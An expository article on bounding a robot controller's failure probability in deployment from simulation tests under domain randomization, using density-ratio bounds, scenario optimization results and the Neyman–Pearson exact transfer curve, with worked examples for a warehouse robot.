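# Transferring violation bounds from a broad randomization distribution to deployment conditions

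## What a violation bound over randomized conditions says

Before a robot controller (the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands) goes onto a real machine, engineers usually test it in simulation. The simulator needs values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction of the floor or the weight of the load, so engineers draw them at random from deliberately wide ranges. They run the controller many thousands of times, count the failures and use elementary statistics to turn the count into an upper bound on the probability of failure. This bound applies to conditions drawn from the simulator's distribution, but conditions in a particular warehouse or hospital follow a different distribution, usually a much narrower one. Transferring the bound means working out how large the failure probability can be under that other distribution. If the probability density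 of every condition in deployment is at most c times its density in simulation, the failure probability in deployment is at most c times the original bound.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means training or testing a controller in a simulator that picks its physical parameters at random, usually over wide ranges. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential example from robot vision, trained a network to locate objects on a table using simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, so that it would cope with real images. Roboticists now randomize physics in the same way. *SSR* (2026), a system for humanoid robots on difficult terrain, covers a wider range of conditions than any single robot will meet. It adds between −2 and 12.5 kg to the robot's base, draws ground friction between 0.2 and 1.25, scales motor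 strength by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and delays actions by up to two control steps.

A wide randomization range is more likely to include the real world's parameters. The method assumes that these parameters have positive probability under the randomization distribution, a hypothesis that *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) writes as a formula. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this. Some designers also use a wide range to compensate for the simulator's inaccuracies. *CTBC* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot on wheels, draws friction from 0.2 to 1.6 partly because its simulator simplifies contact physics.

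Training a controller over too wide a range of conditions makes it overly cautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three settings on a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the ranges the designers chose, 0.27 m/s with wider ones and 0.35 m/s with narrower ones. Designers therefore avoid the widest ranges, but the ones they choose are still much broader than the conditions at any one site. *PIN-WM* (2025) criticizes uniform sampling for generating a space of conditions far larger than the real one. This mismatch makes a test result from such a space hard to apply to a real site.

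A published table of ranges does not always determine the distribution. The standard friction routine in Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework, draws static and dynamic friction independently, then lowers the dynamic value to the static one wherever it is higher, so every clipped draw has equal static and dynamic friction. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) replaced this with a routine that draws dynamic friction first and then draws static friction from the part of the range above it. Both routines use the interval 0.5 to 1.2 but produce different densities, so anyone comparing densities later needs the one the code used.

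### The robot and its failure set

Suppose a mobile robot carries loads around a building and must never hit anything. Its simulator has six uncertain parameters (k = 6): payload, floor friction, floor slope, motor strength, command delay and sensor bias. The engineer rescales each to run from 0 to 1. If friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, for example, a friction of 0.7 becomes 0.5. An operating condition is a point in a six-dimensional unit cube. The simulator draws conditions from the sampling distribution P, which is uniform on that cube, with a density p of 1 inside and 0 outside. The deployment distribution Q, with density q, is the distribution of conditions the robot meets in use.

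The failure set F contains every condition under which this controller violates its safety requirement. F depends on the controller and the simulator's physics, not on how often each condition occurs, so moving the robot to another building changes Q but not F. If a run also includes random pushes or sensor noise, the random seed can count as part of the condition. P(F) is the violation probability under sampling, and Q(F) is the violation probability in deployment. Calafiore and Campi (2005) remark in *Uncertain convex programs* that when P is uniform, the violation probability is the volume of the set of parameters that cause a violation.

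Nobody can write F down, so the only way to find out whether a point belongs to it is to run the simulator there. A finite number of runs can give a violation bound ε, which P(F) does not exceed unless the draws are misleading. The confidence parameter β is the probability of misleading draws.

### Testing a finished controller

Suppose the engineer has finished the controller, tests it on N fresh and independent draws, and sees no failure. If P(F) = v, a single draw misses F with probability 1 − v, and all N draws miss it with probability (1 − v)^N. Setting (1 − ε)^N equal to β and solving gives the bound:

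ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

Any controller with P(F) above ε would have had a probability below β of completing the test without a failure. For the robot, N = 100,000 and β = 0.001, so ε ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one condition in 14,500.

ε is an upper bound on P(F), the probability that the robot fails in the next condition drawn from P. β measures how often a test on 100,000 conditions drawn from P would pass a controller whose failure probability exceeds ε. β is not the probability that the robot fails, and 1 − β is not the probability that P(F) is below ε given this clean record.

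For small ε, the formula is close to ln(1/β)/N, so ten times as many runs cut ε to a tenth. Requiring higher confidence has a much smaller effect because β is inside a logarithm. Lowering β from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the robot's ε only to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The formula does not include the number of parameters k, so a simulator with sixty of them would give the same ε.

If the test produces failures, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution of the failure count. One failure in the robot's 100,000 runs would raise ε from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this interval to certify controllers from reinforcement learning, and draws the starting state and all the noise afresh for every episode because the method needs independent runs. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation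 Rollouts*, derive a bound analogous to the one-sided version of the interval. That version cannot be improved by any method that adds no randomness of its own, so a smaller ε has to come from more runs or from information beyond the failure count.

The bound assumes that the candidate was finished before it was tested. If an engineer tests twenty candidates on the same draws and keeps one with a clean record, that record is more likely to be due to luck. Vincent and colleagues show on a simulated robot hand that the bound then needs a correction. The simplest correction divides β by the number of candidates, which raises the robot's ε to 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ for twenty candidates.

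### Designing a controller on the samples

The bound takes another form when the samples helped to shape the controller. In the scenario approach, a method from control theory, the designer draws N conditions and then picks the cheapest design that meets the requirement in every one of them. The design consists of d adjustable numbers, the decision variables. The problem has to be convex, which means roughly that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Here F depends on the draws, because a different batch would have led to a different controller, so P(F) is itself random. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

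Prob{P(F) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that N draws hit a set of probability ε fewer than d times. The designer sets it equal to β and solves for ε, or fixes ε and β and solves for N. With ten decision variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the answer is 2,942 samples.

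With d = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, which is the zero-failure formula. In general, designing a controller with d decision variables gives the same bound as testing a finished controller and seeing d − 1 failures. If the robot's controller had come from a convex design with ten variables on the same 100,000 draws, ε would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, a little over three times the value from the test.

Calafiore and Campi had earlier bounded the average of P(F) instead, showing that its expected value over all the batches the designer might have drawn is at most d/(N + 1). For ten variables and 100,000 draws, that bound is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. It involves no β, but it describes the method's average performance and gives no assurance about the particular batch drawn. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, restates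 the case in which exactly d of the samples always determine the design. P(F) then follows a beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, which connects the two results because its mean is d/(N + 1) and its tail is the sum above.

The number of design variables, d, is easy to confuse with the number of uncertain parameters, k, but of the two, only d affects how many draws are needed. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) work through a noise-cancelling controller whose plant depends on two uncertain parameters, drawn uniformly from a square, so k = 2. The design variables are two gains and a performance level, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they need 5,206 draws.

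The convex theorem does not cover a neural network trained in simulation. The training problem is not convex, and domain randomization draws new conditions at each episode. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) explicitly contrasts this with the scenario approach, which fixes its batch at the outset. The practical course is to freeze the network and test it on draws not used in training. The robot's 100,000 draws are such a test, so its ε is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ regardless of how its designers arrived at the controller.

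### What the deployment distribution describes

Q can stand for several different things, and the same value of Q(F) means something different in each case.

Q can describe the spread of conditions across a fleet of robots, each with its own motors, sensors and building. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) randomizes mass and inertia to imitate this variability between robots. If Q(F) = 0.001 in a fleet of a thousand, the expected number of robots in failing conditions is one, and such a robot may fail day after day.

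Q can instead describe one site over time, as loads change and floors get wet. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) treats each new day of flying a drone outside as a new draw of the environment. *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) gives the example of a temperature controller in a building, where the weather and occupants change from hour to hour. A Q(F) of 0.001 then means that one run in a thousand fails, and the failures are spread across everyone who uses the site.

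The remaining possibility is a single unit whose parameters never change. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, model the real world as one fixed parameter vector that the learner never observes directly. Q(F) is then 1 if the controller fails in that environment and 0 if it does not, and any value in between expresses uncertainty about which environment it is.

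### Assuming that the simulator is right

Vincent and colleagues' first assumption is that the simulator exactly represents the dynamics during execution and also models the uncertainty in its parameters. The transfer argument keeps the assumption about the dynamics, so the simulator correctly predicts whether the robot fails once the six parameters have their true values. It drops the assumption about the parameter distribution, which allows Q to differ from P while F stays the same.

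The remaining assumption, that the randomized parameters can reproduce real conditions, is a strong idealization. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates wrong parameter values from wrong models and states that there are no perfect simulators. Batteries are one of its examples. Their voltage sags under load and varies with temperature and age, which reduces motor torque, and few simulators include the effect. For the robot, a constant loss of motor strength is a point in the cube, but a loss that appears only during hard braking is not, so no reweighting of the cube will account for it. Using wide ranges to compensate for crude contact physics, as in *CTBC*, also strains the assumption, because there may be no friction value at which the simulator behaves like the real floor. Only real tests can expose errors of this kind. *Reliable and Scalable Robot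 Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real tests with many simulated ones.

### When the conditions follow another distribution

Even with a perfect simulator, ε bounds the probability of violation only under P. Calafiore and Campi observe that the designer uses P both to sample conditions and to measure the quality of the result. They add that P is sometimes the real frequency of the conditions and sometimes only reflects the importance the designer attaches to them. A uniform distribution over wide ranges seldom matches their real frequency.

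For the robot, ε limits the volume of the failure set to 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. A six-dimensional cube of this volume has sides of length 0.20, so the bound allows a failure set that spans a fifth of the range of every parameter. Such a set might cover the combination of slippery floors, heavy loads and weak motors, and a building with those conditions could keep the robot inside the set for most of the working day. P(F) would then be within its bound, but Q(F) would be close to 1.

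## Multiplying the bound by the largest density ratio

Since P(F) is at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, Q(F) can be close to 1 only if the conditions in the robot's failure set are, on average, about 14,500 times as dense in the building as in the simulator. If an engineer can show that no condition is more than, say, four times as dense in the building, then Q(F) is at most four times the bound on P(F), or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

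### The inequality

The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) compares how dense a condition x is in deployment and in sampling, and the ratio bound c is the largest value of w. The failure probability in deployment is the integral of q over the failure set. Since q equals w times p,

Q(F) = ∫_F q(x) dx = ∫_F w(x) p(x) dx

≤ c ∫_F p(x) dx = c P(F)

Together with P(F) ≤ ε, this gives the deployment bound Q(F) ≤ cε.

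The proof uses F only as a region of integration, so F can have any shape and any number of separate pieces, and the controller can be a neural network or a linear feedback law. The proof requires only that p is positive wherever q is. If the site has floors more slippery than any in the simulator, w is infinite there and no finite c exists.

Suppose the robot is deployed in a warehouse where every floor is in the slippery half of the friction range and every load is in the heavy half of the payload range. Within those halves, and across the other four parameters, conditions are spread as evenly as in the simulator. Q is then uniform on a quarter of the cube, where its density is 4, so c = 4. The deployment bound is 4 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, or about one condition in 3,600.

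A warehouse with dry floors and light loads would get the same bound, although the robot is probably safer there. The ratio bound c is never below 1, because p and q both integrate to 1, so q cannot be smaller than p everywhere. Multiplying by c can therefore raise the violation bound but never lower it.

The order of the two distributions also matters, because broad sampling in simulation keeps c finite. If the engineer had simulated only the slippery, heavy quarter and then deployed the robot in conditions drawn from the whole cube, the ratio would be infinite over the other three quarters.

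### Why the confidence parameter stays the same

If P(F) ≤ ε, then Q(F) ≤ cε. The deployment bound can therefore be false only if the violation bound is false, which happens with probability at most β over the draws from P. For the robot this is still 0.001. The argument uses no draws from Q, so it adds no further chance of error if the engineer knows c. An estimate of c from site data can be wrong, and the probability of that error adds to β.

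The same reasoning applies to designs that depend on the samples. F then varies with the batch, but for each batch, P(F) ≤ ε still implies Q(F) ≤ cε.

One test can also cover many sites. If a company has twenty warehouses, each with a ratio bound of at most 4, all twenty deployment bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 0.999, because they follow from the same bound on P(F). The company doesn't have to divide β by twenty, as an engineer would when choosing among twenty controllers tested on the same draws. It can also pick a warehouse after seeing the test results.

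*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) takes the same step with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. It adds this distance to the risk limit and also leaves the confidence level unchanged.

### What a deployment target costs in simulation runs

Often the engineer starts from a target: the failure probability on site must be at most δ. The simulation then has to establish P(F) ≤ δ/c. In a test without failures, the number of runs needed is close to

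N ≈ c ln(1/β)/δ

which is c times the number needed if Q were the sampling distribution.

Suppose the warehouse operator accepts one failing condition in 10,000, so δ = 10⁻⁴, with β = 0.001. If deployment conditions followed P, about 69,000 clean runs would be needed, and the robot's 100,000 would be enough. With c = 4, the requirement rises to about 276,000, so the existing 100,000 are too few.

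Scenario designs scale similarly. Lam and Li (2019) note in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data* that the required sample size is linear in the number of decision variables and inversely proportional to the tolerated violation probability. A convex design with ten decision variables needed 2,942 samples for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.01 at a site with c = 4, the designer needs a bound of 0.0025 under P, which takes about 11,800 samples.

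Older sample-size formulas require slightly more samples for the transfer. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) uses one with an extra logarithm of the risk. In its portfolio problem, the formula gives 209,571 samples for a risk of 0.5% and 1,259,771 for 0.1%, so reducing the risk fivefold takes about six times as many samples.

The factor c matters a lot for very strict targets, which already require a huge number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹. Showing this at 95% confidence by sampling alone takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, assuming the distribution of inputs in operation is known exactly. If the runs came from a broader distribution with c = 4, it would take 12 billion.

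### Origins in chance-constrained optimization

The argument predates domain randomization in robotics and comes from work on chance constraints, which are requirements that must hold with at least a given probability. An ordinary chance constraint assumes one known distribution. Some researchers doubted that the distribution is ever known exactly, so they introduced ambiguous chance constraints, which must hold with at least the given probability under every distribution in some family.

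Nemirovski and Shapiro considered all distributions that give every set a probability between γ₁ and γ₂ times its probability under a reference distribution, where γ₁ ≤ 1 ≤ γ₂. They showed that limiting the violation probability to α under all these distributions is equivalent to limiting it to α/γ₂ under the reference distribution. In the robot's case, the reference distribution is P and γ₂ is c.

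The two-line proof above establishes one direction of this equivalence. The other direction is that a limit looser than α/γ₂ would be unsafe, because some member of the family multiplies the failure probability by γ₂. That member must also leave enough probability outside the failure set, where its density is at least γ₁ times the reference density, so Nemirovski and Shapiro state the equivalence for α up to (1 − γ₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁). With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 4, that covers any α up to 0.25.

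Hu, Hong and So (2013), in *Ambiguous Probabilistic Programs*, credit an earlier study of such families to Shapiro and Ahmed (2004) and work directly with the density ratio w. They use a change of measure to rewrite the deployment probability as an average of w under the reference distribution. They then prove that, for a wide class of restrictions on w, an ambiguous chance constraint becomes an ordinary one with only the risk level changed. When w lies between a and b, the new level is the old one divided by b, as long as the old level is not too large. They prove this for a range of old levels b times as wide as Nemirovski and Shapiro's.

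Beyond that range, the lower limit a gives a tighter bound. If w is at least a everywhere, the safe conditions keep at least a times their probability, so Q(F) is at most 1 − a(1 − P(F)). Hu and colleagues calculate the effect for a = 0.95 and b = 10. To keep Q(F) within a tolerance of 10%, P(F) must be at most 5.3%, whereas dividing by 10 would require 1%. For a tolerance of 5%, the lower limit doesn't help, and P(F) must be at most 0.5%. The refinement doesn't help the robot in the slippery warehouse, because w is zero over most of the cube and so a = 0. The robot's violation probability is also far too small for the lower limit to matter.

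Hu and colleagues also prove that a decision with the smallest failure probability under the reference distribution has the smallest worst-case failure probability over the family. An engineer can therefore compare two controllers by their values of P(F), and the one with the smaller value will have the lower worst case at every site with a given c. This comparison ranks only the worst cases, so the other controller may fail less often in a particular warehouse if its failures happen under conditions that never occur there.

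### Scenario designs and a control experiment

Heinlein, Lucia and Alamo (2024) carry the argument over to scenario designs. They call c the "relative variation distance" and, for a target δ in deployment, δ/c the "perturbed risk level". One of their lemmas puts the perturbed level into Campi and Garatti's theorem:

Prob{Q(F) > δ} ≤ Σ C(N, i) (δ/c)^i (1 − δ/c)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

The reason is that Q(F) can exceed δ only if P(F) exceeds δ/c, and the theorem already limits the probability of that.

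Their other lemma bounds the expected violation probability. Average both sides of Q(F) ≤ cP(F) over all the batches the designer might have drawn. Calafiore and Campi's bound on the expected value of P(F) is d/(N + 1), so the expected value of Q(F) is at most cd/(N + 1). If the robot's controller had come from a convex design with ten variables and 100,000 draws, its deployment bound in the slippery warehouse would be 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the bound on the expected value would be 4.0 × 10⁻⁴.

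Heinlein and colleagues tested these predictions on a control problem. They drew N = 1,000 disturbances from a uniform distribution and used them to compute a design with d = 2. For deployment, they moved probability mass to the corners of the disturbance range, which gave c = 4. They repeated the procedure 800 times and estimated the violation probability of each resulting controller from 40,000 simulated trajectories.

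With these numbers, the expected violation probability is at most 0.0020 under the uniform distribution and at most 0.0080 in deployment. The bound on the tail changes far more. Under the uniform distribution, at most about four designs in 100 million have a violation probability above 0.02, so a designer who ignored the shift would regard such a controller as practically impossible. After the shift to the corners, the limit is 4%, or 32 of the 800 repetitions.

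The predicted distribution of violation probabilities was close to the measured one but slightly overestimated it. With 40,000 trajectories, the standard error of a violation probability near 0.008 is about 0.0004, so the measurements were precise enough for a meaningful comparison.

Such close agreement is unusual for a worst-case bound and probably results from the choice of deployment distribution. Large disturbances push a controlled system hardest, so violations tend to occur near the edges of the range, and the experiment placed the extra mass in the corners. If the extra mass had been in the center, with c still equal to 4, the prediction would have been the same, but the measured violations would probably have been much rarer.

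### When the bound is exact

The slack in the inequality comes from replacing w by its maximum. Without that replacement,

Q(F) = P(F) × (average of w over F)

where the average uses the sampling distribution restricted to F. The failure probability thus grows by the average ratio on the failure set, and it grows by the full factor c only if w equals c throughout F, apart from a part of probability zero.

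In the slippery warehouse, w is 4 in one quarter of the cube and 0 in the rest. A mobile robot that must stop in time is most likely to fail on slippery floors with heavy loads, which is the quarter where w is 4. If all its failures are of this kind, Q(F) is exactly 4P(F), so the factor c is not overcautious for this site. If the failures were scattered evenly over the cube, w would average 1 over the failures and Q(F) would equal P(F). If they all happened with light loads, Q(F) would be zero.

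### The exact transfer curve

When w varies across conditions, even the worst failure set F may have Q(F) below c times P(F), because only a few conditions have the maximum ratio. The exact transfer curve T gives the worst case, where T(ε) is the largest Q(F) over all failure sets F with P(F) at most ε.

The worst failure set F* has the largest Q(F) possible when P(F) is at most ε. Each condition added to F increases both P(F) and Q(F), and w is the increase in Q(F) per unit increase in P(F). We can therefore build F* by adding the conditions with the highest w first and stopping when P(F) reaches ε. F* then contains every condition whose w exceeds some threshold λ, with λ chosen so that P(F*) = ε.

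To check this, take any other set F with P(F) ≤ ε. The conditions in F* but not in F have ratios above λ, and those in F but not in F* have ratios of at most λ. Exchanging one group for the other gives

Q(F*) − Q(F) ≥ λ [P(F*) − P(F)] ≥ 0

so no permitted set has a larger deployment probability than F*.

Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933. In their setting, someone sees an observation from either P or Q and must decide which. If F is the region where they decide for Q, then P(F) is the probability of a false alarm and Q(F) is the probability of detecting Q correctly. The region that gives the best test for a given false-alarm rate is also the worst failure set for a violation bound equal to that rate.

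Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, gives a new derivation and writes the curve as a minimum over all thresholds:

T(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + ∫ max(q − λp, 0) dx }

Every λ gives a valid bound on Q(F). The first term treats the density ratio as λ throughout F, and the integral adds the deployment probability in excess of λ times the randomization probability. At λ = c, the density ratio never exceeds λ, so the integral is zero and the bound is cε. At λ = 1, the integral is the total variation distance, so the bound is ε plus that distance, as in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. Some other λ often gives the smallest bound.

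Tabri's numerical example has three possible outcomes, which can be read as operating conditions. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in sampling and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in deployment, so their ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. To find T(0.35), one first includes all of the condition with ratio 2.5, which uses 0.2 of the sampling probability and contributes 0.5 to the deployment probability. The remaining 0.15 covers half of the condition with ratio 1 and contributes another 0.15, so T(0.35) = 0.65. The basic bound for ε = 0.35 is 2.5 × 0.35 = 0.875. A test can include half an outcome by tossing a coin, but a failure set made of whole conditions cannot include half a condition, so its deployment probability would be at most 0.5. This difference disappears with continuous parameters such as friction, because any region can be cut to the required size.

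If P is uniform and Q is uniform on a smaller box inside P's support, the density ratio is c everywhere in the box. The worst failure set can be any part of the box with probability ε under P, or the whole box once ε reaches 1/c. Hence T(ε) = min(1, cε), and the basic bound is exact while it is below 1.

The bound is somewhat loose when Q is bell-shaped. Let P be a standard normal distribution and Q a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2. The density ratio is highest at the mean, where it equals c = 5, and falls off on both sides. For ε = 0.1, the worst set is the interval from −0.126 to 0.126. Its probability under Q is about 0.47, while the bound is cε = 0.5.

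The slack can be much larger with several parameters. Suppose that each of the robot's six parameters follows a normal distribution at the site, centered in its range with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range. The ratio reaches about 4,030 at the center of the cube, so the basic bound is 0.28. The worst failure set is a six-dimensional ball around the center with volume 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ and radius 0.154. The ratio is well below its peak in much of this ball, so the ball's probability in deployment is only about 0.12. Using the exact curve therefore reduces the bound by more than half and requires no new simulations.

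### How far the general bound can go

The curve T is concave for every pair of distributions because it is 1 minus a curve that *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows is always convex. That convex curve plots the probability of missing Q against the false-alarm probability, and the paper uses it to measure how well an observer can tell from published statistics whether one person's data went into them. Because T is concave, the ratio T(ε)/ε never increases as ε grows. The ratio approaches c as ε goes to zero and is 1 at ε = 1.

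More simulation therefore makes the deployment bound smaller but brings its multiplier closer to c. In the example with six normal parameters, the multiplier at the present ε is about 1,700. If the engineer ran ten times as many simulations without a failure, ε would fall to a tenth of its present value, but the deployment bound would fall by a factor of less than ten. The deployment bound is never larger than cε, and the engineer can use T(ε) instead if the whole function w is available.

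Lam and Li use the same maximization to transfer guarantees for scenario designs. Ideally they would maximize the deployment probability of the actual failure event, but that event can be hard to handle, so they allow every set whose sampling probability is small enough. Some of those sets may be physically absurd, such as the robot's ball at the center of the cube, which describes a controller that fails under average friction and an average load but works at every extreme.

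Without knowledge of F, however, nobody can rule out such a set, so T(ε) is the best possible general bound. A failure set that attains T(ε) satisfies P(F) ≤ ε, so any smaller bound would be wrong for that set. If the engineer knows c but not the rest of w, the best general bound is min(1, cε), because Q might be uniform on a box that contains the whole failure set. In the slippery warehouse, a failure set with a volume of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ could lie entirely among the heavy loads and slippery floors, and the robot would then fail in one in 3,600 deployment conditions.

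## Computing the ratio for narrow deployment conditions

The slippery warehouse has a ratio bound of only 4 because it restricts two of the robot's six parameters, each to half of its range. Many buildings restrict the parameters more. A site with one type of floor, a standard load and a well-maintained robot may use only a small part of every range, and the effects of these restrictions multiply.

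### Uniform ranges

Suppose the simulator draws every parameter independently and uniformly, and conditions at the site are uniform on a smaller box inside the sampled one. If parameter i has a range of width Wᵢ in the simulator and Vᵢ at the site, the density is 1/(W₁W₂…W_k) in the simulator and 1/(V₁V₂…V_k) inside the site's box. The ratio bound is the product of the width ratios:

c = (W₁/V₁) × (W₂/V₂) × … × (W_k/V_k)

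The table applies this formula to sites that fill the same share of each of the robot's six ranges, with β = 0.001.

| Share of each range | c | Deployment bound from 100,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.000069 | 6,905 |
| Half | 64 | 0.0044 | about 442,000 |
| A third | 729 | 0.050 | about 5.0 million |
| A fifth | 15,625 | vacuous (1.08) | about 108 million |

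If a site fills a third of each range, the engineer can promise only that the robot fails in at most one condition in 20. If it fills a fifth of each range, the test gives no assurance, because only about six of the 100,000 draws land in the site's range.

An engineer who can draw conditions from the site's own distribution needs only 6,905 clean runs, no matter how narrow the site is, which is far fewer than a transfer requires. The transfer is useful when the engineer knows only an upper limit on the site's density, or when one test has to cover sites that the company hasn't chosen yet.

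The value of c depends on the shape of each parameter's distribution as well as on the site's ranges. If each parameter followed a triangular distribution over its interval instead of a uniform one, its peak density would be twice as high. With six independent parameters, c would be 64 times as large.

c depends on the number of parameters, but ε does not. With six parameters, the robot's deployment bound stays below 1 if conditions at the site span slightly more than a fifth of each parameter's range. With sixty parameters and the same ε, they would have to span about 85% of each range.

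### Changing the units

Changing the units used to describe the conditions does not change c. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) shows that c is also the largest value of Q(A)/P(A) over all sets of conditions A, and a set of conditions has the same probability in any units.

For example, suppose friction is uniform between 0.2 and 1.2 in the simulator and between 0.2 and 0.4 at the site, so that c = 5. Stopping distance is proportional to 1/friction, so the site covers 60% of the simulator's range of stopping distances, a width ratio of 1.7. This differs from the density ratio, which is still 5, because uniform friction makes long stopping distances rarer than short ones in the simulator.

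The engineer could rewrite the simulator to draw 1/friction uniformly, which would lower c for this site to 3.3. But this would change the sampling distribution, so the old value of ε would no longer apply.

### Normal distributions

Suppose one parameter has mean 0 and standard deviation s in the simulator, and mean m and a smaller standard deviation t at the site, with both distributions normal. The density ratio peaks at ms²/(s² − t²), slightly beyond the site's mean, and its value there is

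c = (s/t) × exp( m² / (2(s² − t²)) )

For independent parameters, these factors multiply. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) derives a general formula that also covers correlated parameters.

If the means agree, c is the product of the ratios of the sampling standard deviations to the site's. A site whose standard deviation is a fifth of the sampling standard deviation in each of six parameters again has c = 15,625. If its mean is also off by one sampling standard deviation in every parameter, each exponential factor is 1.68, and the six factors multiply c by about 23, to roughly 356,000. If the mean is off by two sampling standard deviations in every parameter, c is 4.2 billion.

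A uniform simulator has no such penalty, because its density is the same near the edge of a range as in the middle. The value of c is therefore the same wherever a uniform site lies within the sampled box.

### Heavier tails and exact values

If the site's normal distribution is wider than the simulator's, c is infinite because the simulator's density falls faster and the ratio grows without limit in the tails. The same happens if the two distributions have the same spread but different means. Heinlein and colleagues therefore require the sampling distribution to have the longest tail of all the distributions under consideration.

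A harmless difference between the site and the simulator can make c infinite. Suppose their standard deviations are equal and their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. Five standard deviations from the simulator's mean, the density ratio is still only 1.6. For the robot's ε, the exact transfer curve gives a deployment bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about one and a half times ε. The basic bound gives no useful limit because it uses the ratio at conditions too far from the mean to matter.

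The earlier example of a site with a normal distribution inside the uniform cube, where the ratio was about 4,030, has a similar flaw. That distribution has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ outside the cube, so the ratio is strictly correct only if the engineer truncates the distribution to the cube.

The ratio c is also infinite if an exact value has positive probability at the site but zero probability in the simulator. For example, if a tenth of the robot's runs take place on perfectly level floors, a slope of exactly zero has probability 0.1 at the site, but probability zero in a simulator that draws slope from a continuous range. Heinlein and colleagues note that c is finite only if the sampling distribution has positive probability at every such value.

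### Dependent parameters

The product formula assumes that the site's parameters vary independently, but real parameters often have common causes. For instance, an old battery weakens the motors, and a cold morning may affect both the floor and the sensors. This dependence concentrates the site's conditions in a smaller part of the box, which raises their density there.

If two normal parameters have correlation ρ at the site but are uncorrelated in the simulator, and their means are the same in both, the correlation multiplies c by 1/√(1 − ρ²). If all six of the robot's parameters had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the factor would be 135. At a site where each parameter's spread is a fifth of its sampling spread, c would then rise from 15,625 to about 2.1 million.

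When each parameter's spread at the site is half the sampling spread, c is 64 if the parameters are independent but infinite with the same correlations as before. The correlations make the six values tend to rise and fall together, so the site's variance along the direction in which they all increase is 1.375 times the simulator's, and the site has the heavier tail. To keep c finite, the simulator needs enough variance in every direction, including those that combine several parameters.

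A table of ranges can hide this problem, as an example with static and dynamic friction shows. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* replaced Isaac Lab's independent draws of the two coefficients between 0.5 and 1.2. Suppose that static friction at a site is uniform between 0.6 and 1.2, and that dynamic friction is uniform between 0.1 below the static value and the static value itself. The site's values cover nearly all of both ranges, and the width ratios multiply to 1.17. But the ratio bound c for those independent draws is 8.2, because the site's conditions occupy only a thin strip of the square of friction pairs that the draws cover. If the gap between the coefficients never exceeded 0.01, c would be about 82.

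With more parameters, the conditions may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Suppose two causes, such as temperature and load, determine all six of the robot's parameters. Two of the parameters vary uniformly over their full ranges, and each of the other four stays within 1% of its range of the value implied by the first two. For given values of the first two, each of the other four then covers only 2% of its range, so c is 50⁴, or 6.25 million. A simulator that draws the two causes and calculates the parameters from them would avoid most of this increase.

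### Disturbances redrawn during a run

Many simulators also draw new sensor noise or pushes while the robot moves. These draws are part of the operating condition, so each one adds a dimension. The natural logarithm of c is called the Rényi divergence of order infinity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that this divergence adds over independent draws, so the ratio bounds multiply.

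A ratio of 1.1 per step compounds to about 13,800 over 100 steps, which a controller acting 50 times a second takes in two seconds. The robot's deployment bound is then 0.95, and one more step raises it above 1, where it is vacuous. To keep c at 64 over 1,200 steps, the ratio per step would have to stay below 1.0035.

Less frequent disturbances have the same effect over longer runs. The *SSR* simulator pushes its humanoid every 12 seconds with a velocity between −0.4 and 0.4 m/s. If real pushes came equally often but filled only half of that range, each would double the ratio c, assuming a push is described by a single number. The ratio would be 32 for a one-minute run with five pushes and about 10¹⁵ for a ten-minute run with fifty.

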